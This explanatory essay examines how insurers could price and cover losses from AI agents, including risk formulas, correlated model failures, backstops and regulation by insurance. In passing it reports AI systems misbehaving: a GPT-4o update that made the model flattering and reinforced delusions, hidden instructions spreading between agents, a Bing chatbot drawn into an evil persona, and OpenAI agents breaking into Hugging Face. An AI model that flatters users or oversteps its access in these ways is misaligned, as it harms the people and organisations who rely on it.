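P = (1 + θ) · E[L] + λ · CVaR95

Here E[L] is the expected claim from the first formula, and θ is a percentage added to it. CVaR95, short for conditional value at risk, is the average claim in the worst 5% of cases. The number λ sets how much the insurer charges for those cases.

The worst-5% average is the insurer's average payout on the five costliest of 100 identical tasks. Two of the 100 lead to a claim, and the insurer pays 0.9 × 0.9 × $25,000, or $20,250, on each. The other three of the five cost nothing, so the average is $40,500 ÷ 5, or $8,100. If θ is 0.25 and λ is 0.05, the premium is 1.25 × $405 plus 0.05 × $8,100, or about $911.

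### How much depends on the charge for bad cases

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues set θ at 0.05, added $50 for administration and tried values of λ from 0 to 1. With those settings, the premium for this task could range from $475 to $8,575. The choice of λ can therefore affect the premium more than anything the insurer learns from the trace.

A high λ may also make premiums too high for tasks that fail independently. If an insurer covered 10,000 such tasks, good and bad results would largely cancel out, and even the worst 5% of outcomes would cost it only about $463 per task on average. It would need a much larger reserve if one faulty model could make thousands of the tasks fail together.

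### From an agent's steps to a price

Xu and colleagues estimate p, the probability of failure, by scoring each step in the trace. The most important factor is whether anyone can undo the step. Reading a file has an irreversibility score of 0, sending an email 0.8, and permanently deleting data 1. The method multiplies this score by another for other features, such as how much the step could affect, so a step that changes nothing always scores zero. A further formula combines all the scores into p.

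In the main example, a coding agent fixes the way a program reads dates and then makes a bulk change to a live customer database. Six of the agent's ten steps only read files. The estimated chance of failure is 5.9% after the agent edits the program, rises to 22.6% when it changes the live database without a trial run, and falls to 22.1% after a final check.

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324, or 42% of the amount at risk. Few companies would pay that, and a short review by an engineer would be a better option. Xu and colleagues assume such a review costs $80, and removing even half of the expected loss would save more than $3,200. The method is more useful here as a warning to stop the agent than as a way to price insurance.

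The insurer would have to set its price before seeing how a task went. It would base its rates on completed tasks and use the steps taken so far in the current task to decide whether to interrupt it. The contract would have to state these rules in advance.

The method also needs an agent with a defined role, limited permissions and many comparable past tasks. An agent that only issues refunds might qualify, but Xu and colleagues say the method cannot price an agent that invents new goals or explores freely. They also show mathematically that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features required to describe each task.

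### Results on simulated customers

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks, comparing it with charging every customer of a product the same price. The single price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while the trace-based price differed by $569.

A single price works badly because expected claims differ so much across the simulated tasks. The expected claim is about $75,200 for a financial task and $300 for a document task. Under the single price, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task, while financial customers paid up to $55,000 too little. Pricing by type of customer and task also reduced the error, but by less than using the trace did.

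The $569 result follows largely from how the simulation works. For each task, the program first chose a hidden probability of failure. It then used that probability to generate the agent's steps, with some random variation, and multiplied it by an average cost to get the "correct" loss. The trace-based method was therefore estimating a number that the program had already used to create the trace. Its success shows that the calculation works if traces contain good information about risk, but it doesn't show that real traces contain such information.

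Evidence from real traces is weaker. Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 traces of coding agents and checked which tasks had failed. The score rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A neural network trained on the same kind of traces reached 68%. An insurer using this score would probably make pricing errors much larger than $569, although even a perfect estimate of risk could not predict every failure.

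The dollar amounts are also assumptions. To check that they were plausible, Xu and colleagues collected 31 public cases, none of which was an insurance claim over an AI agent. The cases include the Air Canada ruling and a cyberattack that cost an estimated $2.3 billion.

### The expert check and the coding traces

An expert reviewed the labels the method assigned to 300 real coding traces and accepted 295 of them unchanged. But the review sheet already contained suggested answers, which people tend to accept. The expert judged the reasoning behind the estimated loss sound for only 53.7% of the traces and partly sound for the rest. This review supports the general approach more than the exact loss amounts.

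Xu and colleagues then used 1,000 real coding traces to estimate how checking the risky steps would affect losses. Checks on 18.8% of tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same reduction but stepped in on 51.3% of tasks.

A simpler rule also worked fairly well. Stepping in whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool, such as one that deletes data, cut the figure by about 54%, to $5,018. Reading the trace more closely did better than the simple rule and required fewer checks.

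These agents had already finished their tasks when Xu and colleagues calculated how much a check would have saved, using their own assumptions about losses and the check's effect. Savings could be smaller in a trial where employees reviewed live tasks, especially if they missed mistakes.

Better information also did not guarantee that the insurer could pay its claims. In a separate simulation with λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in 23.8% of trials. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The simulation left out the reserves and reinsurance an insurer would have, but the result suggests that a price high enough to protect the insurer may be more than many customers will pay.

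### When the riskiest customers buy the most cover

A company usually knows more about its AI agents than its insurer does. If the insurer can't tell safe customers from risky ones, the risky ones have more reason to buy, which economists call adverse selection.

Suppose two online shops use agents to issue refunds. One caps each refund at $200 and has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, while the other has no cap and an expected loss of $9,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both $5,000, before expenses. The careful shop finds this far too expensive and doesn't buy. The insurer is left with the careless shop and expects to lose $4,000 on it, so it raises the price to $9,000, which makes the policy even less attractive to careful shops.

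Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. When all customers paid a single price, low-risk customers left, financial customers made up a growing share of those who remained, and the price rose towards the cost of covering them.

Differences between agents can be hard to see from outside. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability. The results varied greatly, apparently because of the developers' safeguards. An insurer that asked only how advanced each model was would have missed this difference.

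The insurance buyers surveyed by the Geneva Association (2025) showed early signs of adverse selection. According to the association's summary, companies that used generative AI extensively or had already suffered a serious AI incident tended to be more interested in insurance.

A riskier company's interest in buying cover is a problem only if the insurer cannot see the extra risk and charge for it. The insurer can ask how much a company uses AI and whether it has had incidents, but learning whether employees follow the company's rules for its agents is harder. Test results can help, because a careful company can share good ones to ask for a lower price, and the insurer can be suspicious of a company that refuses to share any.

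### When insurance makes customers less careful

Insurance can also make customers less careful once they are covered, a problem called moral hazard. The careful shop might buy a policy, raise its refund cap from $200 to $2,000 and stop paying an employee to review unusual requests. The shop would save on wages, while the insurer would pay for most of the extra mistakes. Such a change would take time to spread among human staff, but a new setting on an agent applies to every conversation at once.

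Insurers commonly respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer. In the $50,000 example, the customer would bear at least $27,500 because of the deductible, the limit and its 10% share. The customer would still have a good reason to prevent the loss, but much less insurance. A small deductible would do less to discourage carelessness about very large losses.

Xu and colleagues suggest further conditions. Customers would have to disclose what their agents do, how independently they work and how much money they can move. A customer that moved a coding agent into medical or financial decisions without telling the insurer could lose some or all of its cover. A major model upgrade would lead to a new assessment or a different price.

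Such conditions protect the insurer from a customer that takes more risk after buying the policy. But a customer could also break them unknowingly, for example if a shop's software supplier replaced the model without notice. A buyer should check whether the insurer can refuse a claim unrelated to the change.

If an insurer pays for every failure of a vendor's agent, the vendor has less reason to spend money on preventing failures. Its reputation and the price of its next policy would still give it a reason, but only if customers and insurers can find out how often the agent fails.

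### Underwriters' confidence in their customers

Underwriters seem fairly confident that their customers manage AI risks well. In 45% of responses to the Lloyd's Market Association survey, they rated customers' existing controls as adequate to keep the risk acceptable in most cases. In another 37%, they rated the controls as adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and in only 18% did they call them inadequate.

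Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports a survey of 3,235 senior business and technology leaders in 24 countries, carried out in August and September 2025. Only 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

Trout and colleagues conclude that the difference between the 45% and the 21% "should raise red flags". If they had included the underwriters who thought controls were adequate against severe losses, the gap would have been 82% to 21%.

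But the two surveys asked different questions:

- The underwriters were considering AI in general, including self-driving cars and tax software. Deloitte asked about autonomous agents.
- A company's controls can be adequate without being "mature".
- Many of the companies in Deloitte's survey may have had few agents to govern. Nearly three-quarters planned to deploy them within two years.
- Underwriters may have turned away the companies with the worst controls, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge.

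The underwriters' answers are also weak evidence of how good the controls are. The survey collected 144 responses, and no scenario received more than 19. In the scenario about wrong professional advice, 89% of responses rated controls as adequate, but a third answered "don't know" when asked whether customers were testing their AI properly. The survey recorded underwriters' opinions and collected no data on customers' actual controls or claims.

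Underwriters expected the risk to grow. *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), the press release for the survey, quotes David Powell, the Lloyd's Market Association's head of technical underwriting, as saying that underwriters were already seeing "early indicators" of how AI could contribute to claims. If underwriters overestimate their customers' controls, they will probably charge too little at first and raise prices sharply once claims arrive.

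### What buyers might pay

Actual premiums are harder to find than methods for calculating them. Neither Trout and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues quote a market price. Xu and colleagues say their figures, including the $12,324 premium in the database example, are not calibrated for any real AI provider.

According to Trout and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the business leaders in the Geneva Association's survey said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated generative AI cover. For a company that now pays $20,000 a year for insurance, that means at least $2,000 more. The hypothetical bank's $4,800 premium would be a 24% increase, which some of those buyers might refuse.

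A company comparing quotes should ask what would make the price change during the year. One insurer might charge a fixed premium based on revenue, while another might charge for each conversation the agent handles. Paying per conversation could be cheaper during a trial but far more expensive once the agent serves every customer.

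## What happens when one model fails at many companies at once

The online bank's premium in the previous section included a 20% charge for the risk that many policyholders would claim at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. A faulty update to a model that thousands of companies use could cause this. Selling more policies does not reduce the risk.

### Why pooling fails

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $200,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will very rarely have more than 130. Charging each company $2,600 would almost always cover the claims. A large pool makes the insurer's costs much more predictable. If it covered only 100 companies, it would expect one claim but would have three or more about 8% of the time.

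This does not work when the losses share a cause. Xu and colleagues suppose that a common failure happens with probability q and changes every customer's loss in the same year. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss tends to:

q(1 − q)(E[sys] − E[id])²

E[sys] is the average loss per customer in a common failure, and E[id] is the average in an ordinary year. The number of policies does not appear in the result. In a large pool, the average loss is close to one of these two figures, and adding customers does not bring the two closer together.

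If q is 1%, E[sys] is $200,000 and E[id] is $1,000, the mean loss per policy is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,990. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the mean, stays near $19,800 however many policies the insurer sells, compared with about $199 for the 10,000 independent risks above.

An insurer that charged 10,000 customers $2,990 each would collect $29.9 million a year. Claims would cost about $10 million in an ordinary year and $2 billion in a year with a common failure. Even if the insurer saved its whole surplus, it would need about 99 ordinary years to cover one such failure. With 100,000 customers, both the surplus and the claims from a common failure would be ten times larger, so the insurer would still need about 99 years.

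The insurer could instead raise $2 billion from investors before selling any policies. If the investors wanted 10% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost would be $200 million a year, or $20,000 per customer. Few companies would pay that to insure against an expected loss of $2,990.

Spreading customers across several models helps somewhat. If they were split evenly among three models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the standard deviation would fall to about $11,400. The insurer would have roughly a 3% chance each year of losing about $670 million, instead of a 1% chance of losing $2 billion.

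The insurer also has to guess q. If q were actually 3%, the mean loss would be $6,970, more than twice the premium. Ten years without a common failure would not show that 3% was too high, because even at 3% a year, that would happen about 74% of the time.

### How many companies depend on the same models

Trout and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, a figure from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Elsewhere, they describe it as a share of the market in which businesses pay to use models through an API, a connection between their software and the provider's. That market excludes companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers, so the figure doesn't cover all AI agents.

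A fault at one provider would mainly affect that provider's customers, and each provider offers several models with different weaknesses, so 80% of agents would not necessarily fail together. An insurer needs to know how many of its own policyholders use each model. Trout and colleagues say nobody is systematically tracking such figures.

### How a common failure could start

In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model had become too flattering and was reinforcing some users' delusions. After a similar update, refund agents at every shop using the model might start approving refunds they should refuse, even though the shops had changed nothing.

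Ordinary software has already failed at many companies at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that direct losses at Fortune 500 companies would reach $5.4 billion.

Agents built on the same software can share a weakness, so one attack may work on all of them. Researchers found one such weakness that could have exposed customer data through any agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Researchers have also shown that hidden instructions can spread from one agent to another, though Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from an attack of this kind. Fast updates help because they may remove a weakness before many criminals learn to use it.

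Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which agents run. Cyber insurers have studied cloud outages for years, so they understand them better than other failures that hit many companies at once. Many software developers also keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. This works well when a model stops responding, but an agent that keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers may not trigger the switch.

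AI agents can cause failures by affecting one another. In early 2023 users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to act as an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Agents that trade or set prices could create similar feedback loops with larger financial losses, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues believe that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

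A court ruling could also cause a wave of claims without any technical failure. If an appeal court expanded companies' liability for what their agents do, thousands of existing policies could become more expensive for insurers at once. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in the law helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

### What insurers say they fear

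Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused by an AI provider's mistake.

Chubb's decision not to cover events that could affect many customers at once is consistent with this, as are the exclusions that Verisk's Jenny Soubra said insurers were discussing. But both are responses to what could happen. Although OpenAI's agents entered several organisations' systems in 2026, nobody has reported a wave of insurance claims as a result.

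### Limits and clauses that combine claims

Xu and colleagues conclude that pricing each customer's policy accurately cannot solve this problem, and that insurers also need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support. Each of these reduces the insurer's loss partly by shifting it to someone else.

An aggregate limit is the most an insurer will pay one customer for all claims in a policy year. If the insurer with 10,000 customers set a $50,000 aggregate limit for failures that affect many customers at once, its worst year would cost $500 million instead of $2 billion. Each customer would have to pay the other $150,000 itself. The insurer would still owe money to all 10,000 at once, because the limit applies to each policy separately.

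The insurer could set a single maximum for all its customers instead. With a shared limit of $100 million, each of them would receive $10,000. The insurer would never owe more than $100 million, but a customer couldn't know in advance how much it would receive, because the amount would depend on how many others claimed.

Policies also contain aggregation clauses, which treat related claims as one. Suppose a software vendor has a policy that pays up to $5 million per claim and $10 million per year. A model update makes its support agent give bad advice, and three clients lose $4 million each. If these losses count as three claims, the insurer pays $10 million and the vendor owes $2 million. If they count as one, the insurer pays $5 million and the vendor owes $7 million.

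Insurers and policyholders could easily disagree about whether related AI errors count as one loss or several. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. With AI, a single bad dataset could cause similar false answers months apart and in different countries, so the usual tests of time and place do not help much. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state directly whether such answers count as one loss.

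These clauses normally combine claims under one customer's policy but do not merge them with claims from the other 9,999 customers. They can therefore reduce each payment but not the number of customers who claim.

### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach for now is to exclude losses that start with the model's provider, including outages, defects and hallucinations (false answers a model makes up). An insurer could then cover mistakes in how a customer set up its agent, which are less likely to happen at many companies at once.

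An exclusion for any error caused by the underlying model would leave a large gap in coverage, because many companies buy AI insurance out of worry that the model will produce false information. If an airline's AI agent gave a customer a refund rule that didn't exist, the insurer could attribute the error to the model and refuse to pay, even if no other company had the same problem. An exclusion limited to failures that affect many companies would better match the insurer's concern about many claims at once.

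It may also be impossible to prove where the error started. The airline's instructions might have been unclear, the model might have ignored them, or both. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers often cannot tell which without detailed technical logs. As with other AI exclusions, poor records could leave the insurer paying for losses it meant to exclude.

### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

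An insurer can pass part of the loss from a shared failure to a reinsurer. If the reinsurer agreed to pay up to $200 million once the losses from one event passed $50 million, the insurer in the example would still bear $1.8 billion of the $2 billion.

Reinsurers can cover large disasters because a hurricane in Florida does not usually coincide with an earthquake in Japan. A model can fail in both places at the same time, so a reinsurer gains less by covering insurers in many countries. Trout and colleagues advise reinsurers to require insurers to track their customers' use of AI and exclude some common failures. These exclusions would protect the reinsurer but leave businesses with part of the loss.

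Catastrophe bonds draw on a larger pool of money. Investors put, say, $300 million into a separate account, where it earns them interest. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions before the bond ends, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Because they put the money in at the start, the insurer need not worry that they will refuse to pay.

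But the bond covers losses only up to $300 million, and only if the failure meets its conditions. Investors also want a high return, and such bonds make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Someone would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster before selling the bond, and a fair price is hard to set because AI developers know far more about their models than investors do.

A severe AI failure could also cause insurers to lose money on their investments just as claims arrive, if it made AI companies' shares fall sharply. Trout and colleagues report that these companies account for about three-quarters of the US stock market's returns since ChatGPT's launch.

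### How much cover AI developers can buy

The developers have struggled to buy enough insurance for themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits (summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). OpenAI had secured only about $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, while the lawsuits against it could cost billions. Insurers feared "nuclear verdicts", meaning unprecedented damages awards against young technology companies.

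The $300 million figure was disputed, and Semafor treated it as the most OpenAI might have. Even that was small compared with the roughly $60 billion OpenAI had raised. The company was considering self-insurance, which means paying losses from its own money instead of buying a policy.

Anthropic was already doing this in part, using some of its own funds for the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright lawsuit. According to EconoFact, that was the largest copyright settlement in history. These lawsuits were about how the companies trained their models, not about agents' mistakes, but they show that one developer's liability can be several times the cover a competitor could find.

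A year later, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its Form S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warned in the filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

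Companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence that the company had not found a policy it could rely on to cover one.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors and officers insurance. If these indemnities covered errors by Anthropic's models, one fault could bring the company claims from many customers, each with no maximum. Indemnities for copyright claims, which are more common in the industry, would not have that effect.

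Anthropic's ability to pay for its own losses has grown much more than its reported insurance. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand, about 87 times the copyright settlement. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the cash is not a reserve for claims. After a serious failure, the company might also lose customers and find it harder to raise more money.

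A developer's self-insurance does little for the businesses that use its models. If a faulty update made agents at thousands of shops delete the shops' order databases, the shops' contracts might still limit what each could recover. The developer might not be legally required to pay them all, even if it had enough money to do so.

### A mutual insurer for developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers, who share one another's losses. Trout and colleagues suggest one for leading AI developers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani and two AIUC colleagues (2026), proposes a similar mutual whose members would also review one another's incidents and share the cost of safety research. The precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by companies in the US nuclear power industry.

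Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing $50 billion in damage. If they shared losses equally, each would instead have about a 5% chance a year of losing $10 billion. Each developer's expected loss would stay the same, but a company might survive losing $10 billion and not $50 billion.

With only five members, however, the mutual has the same problem as an ordinary insurer. One attack that worked on every member's models would leave them all with claims and no one else to share the cost. The careful members would also pay for the careless ones, unless the mutual could inspect members' systems and charge them different prices. Competing companies may be reluctant to allow that.

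AIUC has a financial interest in this idea because it sells the kind of standards and tests a mutual would need. A mutual also might not help the shops much. If it insured developers' liability, it would pay only when a developer was liable, so it would not fill the gaps left by liability limits in the developers' contracts.

### Terrorism insurance after 9/11

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For costlier disasters, they expect governments to provide most of the money. The first precedent they cite is terrorism insurance.

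Before September 2001, many US property policies covered terrorism without charging for it, as many policies now cover AI. The attacks caused about $42 billion in property losses in today's money. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism, and some businesses could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans. Airlines stopped flying and major construction projects halted until the government stepped in.

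Congress created a backstop, a programme under which the government pays part of insurers' losses from a large terrorist attack. Insurers began selling terrorism cover again because they knew they would not bear all of the worst losses.

Trout and colleagues warn that AI insurance could disappear in the same way after a disaster. They estimate that $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if businesses also lost their insurance and stopped using AI. The estimate draws on scenarios for cyberattacks, so it is rough at best. Companies might also keep using AI without insurance, as many appear to do now.

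### The Price-Anderson Act

The second precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on accidents at US nuclear power plants. It divides the cost into layers:

1. Ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million.
2. The nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion.
3. The government stands behind the rest, although the Act leaves Congress to decide how much to pay.

After a $20 billion accident, insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the industry $13 billion, leaving Congress to consider the remaining $6.5 billion. Because every plant's owner contributes to the second layer, each has a reason to care about safety at the others. Trout and colleagues credit the system with bringing insurers into the market and getting electricity companies to build plants, and say it has earned the government a modest profit.

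An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act would need a clear rule on who pays, because an AI disaster could involve a model's developer, a software vendor and thousands of businesses that use the product. A nuclear accident happens at a known plant, in an industry whose plants the government already licenses and inspects. Without similar powers over AI, the government would be promising to pay for losses caused by systems it could not examine.

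### Whether a backstop subsidises risk

Critics object that a government backstop lets companies keep the profits from a dangerous activity while taxpayers bear its worst losses. If an AI disaster cost $100 billion and the industry paid only the first $10 billion, the government would owe $90 billion. If such a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, that promise would be worth $900 million annually. If the government charged nothing for it, developers would have less reason to delay a risky model or pay for better safeguards.

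Trout and colleagues accept this criticism of the terrorism programme. They call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. They prefer the nuclear approach, in which the industry pays a large share before the government does.

They also argue that taxpayers are already exposed, because a government would probably rescue important companies and help victims after a disaster whether or not it had promised to. A formal backstop would let the government charge developers in advance and set security rules in return. This is a good argument for charging developers but a weaker one for promising to pay, since a government could impose both the fees and the rules without a backstop. Some of Trout's co-authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would benefit from a cheap backstop.

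The government would also face the insurers' problem of estimating q. If the chance of the $100 billion disaster were 0.1% a year, a fair fee for the backstop would be $90 million. If it were 3%, the fee would be $2.7 billion.

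## Whether insurance makes AI agents safer

A fee for a government backstop would give AI developers a financial reason to be careful. Supporters of AI insurance expect private insurers to do the same for companies that use agents. An insurer that pays for failures wants fewer of them, so it should demand safeguards, charge careless companies more and refuse to cover the worst of them. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance.

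### The argument that insurers act as regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue, argues that insurers often understand risks better than government agencies do. The Cato Institute's condensed version, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, explains that insurers also have strong reasons to reduce those risks. Once a customer has paid the premium, every loss the customer avoids saves the insurer money. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can also require customers to use it, lower its prices and win customers from its rivals.

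Insurance prices can be more flexible than rules. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $2,000 in losses at each of two shops, and their insurer offers each a $2,000 discount for installing it. If the safeguard costs one shop $500 and the other $5,000, only the first will install it. A law requiring the safeguard would make the second shop spend $5,000 to prevent $2,000 in losses.

AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, apply the argument to AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in their company. They trace the idea to Benjamin Franklin, who started a fire insurance company in Philadelphia in 1752. The company set rules for how people built their houses and sent inspectors to check. Dattani says nobody will buy policies from insurers whose rules are too strict, but insurers will pay more claims if their rules are too lax,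 so they have reason to avoid both.

Insurance can also make customers less careful, so it makes agents safer only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for that. Trout (2025) calls this a "net regulatory effect" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Suppose a company's agent causes expected losses of $100,000 a year. After buying insurance, the company relaxes its checks and expected losses rise to $130,000. The insurer then requires safeguards that reduce them to $110,000. The insurer has prevented $20,000 in expected losses a year, but the agent is still less safe than before the company bought the policy.

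### What has to go right

For liability insurance to make an agent safer, four conditions must hold:

1. The company that causes the harm is legally responsible for it.
2. The insurer can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.
3. The insurer charges less for the safe one, or refuses to cover the other.
4. The company cares enough about the price or the cover to change what it does.

Comments from the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the request. If a developer never pays for such an incident, its liability insurer has no claim to learn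 from and little reason to raise the premium.

A company can reduce its liability without reducing harm. Trout warns that liability insurers will prefer legal manoeuvres to better safeguards when the manoeuvres are cheaper, and cites evidence that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information.

Insurers also have trouble assessing the risk. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance before offering cover, but insurers cannot currently verify whether customers have the safeguards they describe.

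Even an accurate discount may be too small to matter. In the pricing example, a 25% discount would save the online bank $1,200 a year, enough for 15 of the $80 engineer reviews that Xu and colleagues assumed. That is very little for an agent that handles 200,000 conversations a year. The insurer would have much more influence if it could refuse cover that the bank needed to satisfy a business partner.

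### The record of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would find out which security measures worked and reward companies that adopted them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers did little to strengthen customers' security.

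Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly. Attackers kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Insurers also had a reason not to collect detailed incident reports, because people suing their customers might obtain them. As a result, insurers struggled to identify the most important security measures. Most set premiums by revenue and industry instead, so a customer that improved its security could expect to pay about the same.

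Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. Trout credits this point to Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who published a critique of regulation by insurance in 2022. Suppose an insurer spends $10,000 improving a shop's refund agent, which cuts expected claims from $9,000 to $4,000 a year. If the premium stays the same, the insurer needs two years to recover its money. But after one year, a rival that spent nothing can offer the shop a much cheaper policy.

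Insurance may have encouraged some cyberattacks. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that when insurers pay ransoms, they help hackers fund more attacks, which increase demand for insurance.

CSIS accepts much of this criticism. It argues that cyber insurers failed as regulators because they never built ways to inspect customers' systems, pool incident data or agree on standards, but that governments and insurers could do so for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will manage this, because AI systems are even harder to assess than ordinary computer networks. They want governments to require companies to report AI harms and test their systems.

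The sceptics have better evidence about what happened in cyber insurance. But AI insurers have the advantage of being able to run thousands of tests on an agent before they cover it. Those tests would improve safety only if the results affected the premium or the decision to offer cover.

### Small policies get less attention

Trout finds that insurers do more to prevent losses when a policy is large or a single disaster could be very expensive. People in the industry said insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Similarly, in studies of pollution insurance, cover for severe accidents such as oil spills appears to have reduced harm, while cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it.

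Most AI policies now on sale are too small to justify an expensive technical review of each buyer, such as a shop that buys $100,000 of cover. Cheap automated tests might be worthwhile, but an insurer is more likely to use a questionnaire for a small policy.

### When customers trust an "insured" agent too much

Insurance can make an agent look safer than it is. A hotel manager who hears that a voice agent is insured might stop listening to recordings of its calls, even though the insurance only pays out after certain failures.

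In the interview *What Will You Build For*, Kvist acknowledges that private oversight can fail and gives the credit rating agency Moody's in 2008 as an example. Many investors had relied on agencies' ratings instead of examining the debts themselves. The Cosmos Institute, which published the interview, has a venture arm that backs AIUC.

Confidence can also increase the total number of mistakes by encouraging companies to use agents more. Suppose an insurer's requirements cut an agent's error rate from two per 1,000 conversations to one. If the company then uses the agent for 300,000 conversations a year instead of 100,000, errors rise from 200 to 300, and the agent harms more customers even though each conversation is safer. The change could still reduce mistakes overall if employees would have made more of them than the agent in the extra 200,000 conversations.

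### Electrical fires

AIUC and its allies often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which US property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. In 1996, UL introduced a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking. The US electrical code began requiring the devices in 1999.

According to Trout and colleagues, government engineers estimated that these devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

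Insurers deserve some credit for creating UL and forming the association that drafts the electrical code. But they no longer fund UL, and builders installed the devices because the code required them. The fire figures also don't separate the effect of the devices from that of better wiring and appliances. This history is better evidence that compulsory technical standards can improve safety than that insurance premiums can.

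The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, because agents change much faster than electrical products.

### Deaths under anaesthesia

Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s led US insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists to start the closed claims project. Researchers collected confidential records of finished claims, looked for common causes of injury and recommended safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for policyholders who adopted these practices.

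Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. The second figure is harder to interpret because the share would also fall if patients made more claims for minor injuries.

Other research suggests a smaller improvement. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, a survey from a teaching hospital, reports that most recent studies found fewer than one anaesthesia-related death per 10,000 patients, between a third and a half of the rate in studies from the 1980s. The two comparisons start in different decades, and studies count these deaths in different ways, so both could be right.

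The cause of the improvement is hard to prove. Over the same period, hospitals adopted pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* describes a review of randomised trials in which the devices reduced cases of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were too small to detect such an effect. If one patient in 10,000 dies, a trial would need roughly 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% drop in the death rate.

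The closed claims project still supports AIUC's argument better than the other examples. Insurers held records from many hospitals, and doctors could find patterns in them that no single hospital would have seen. AI insurers could do something similar, but they would first need to have enough claims and be willing to share them with competitors.

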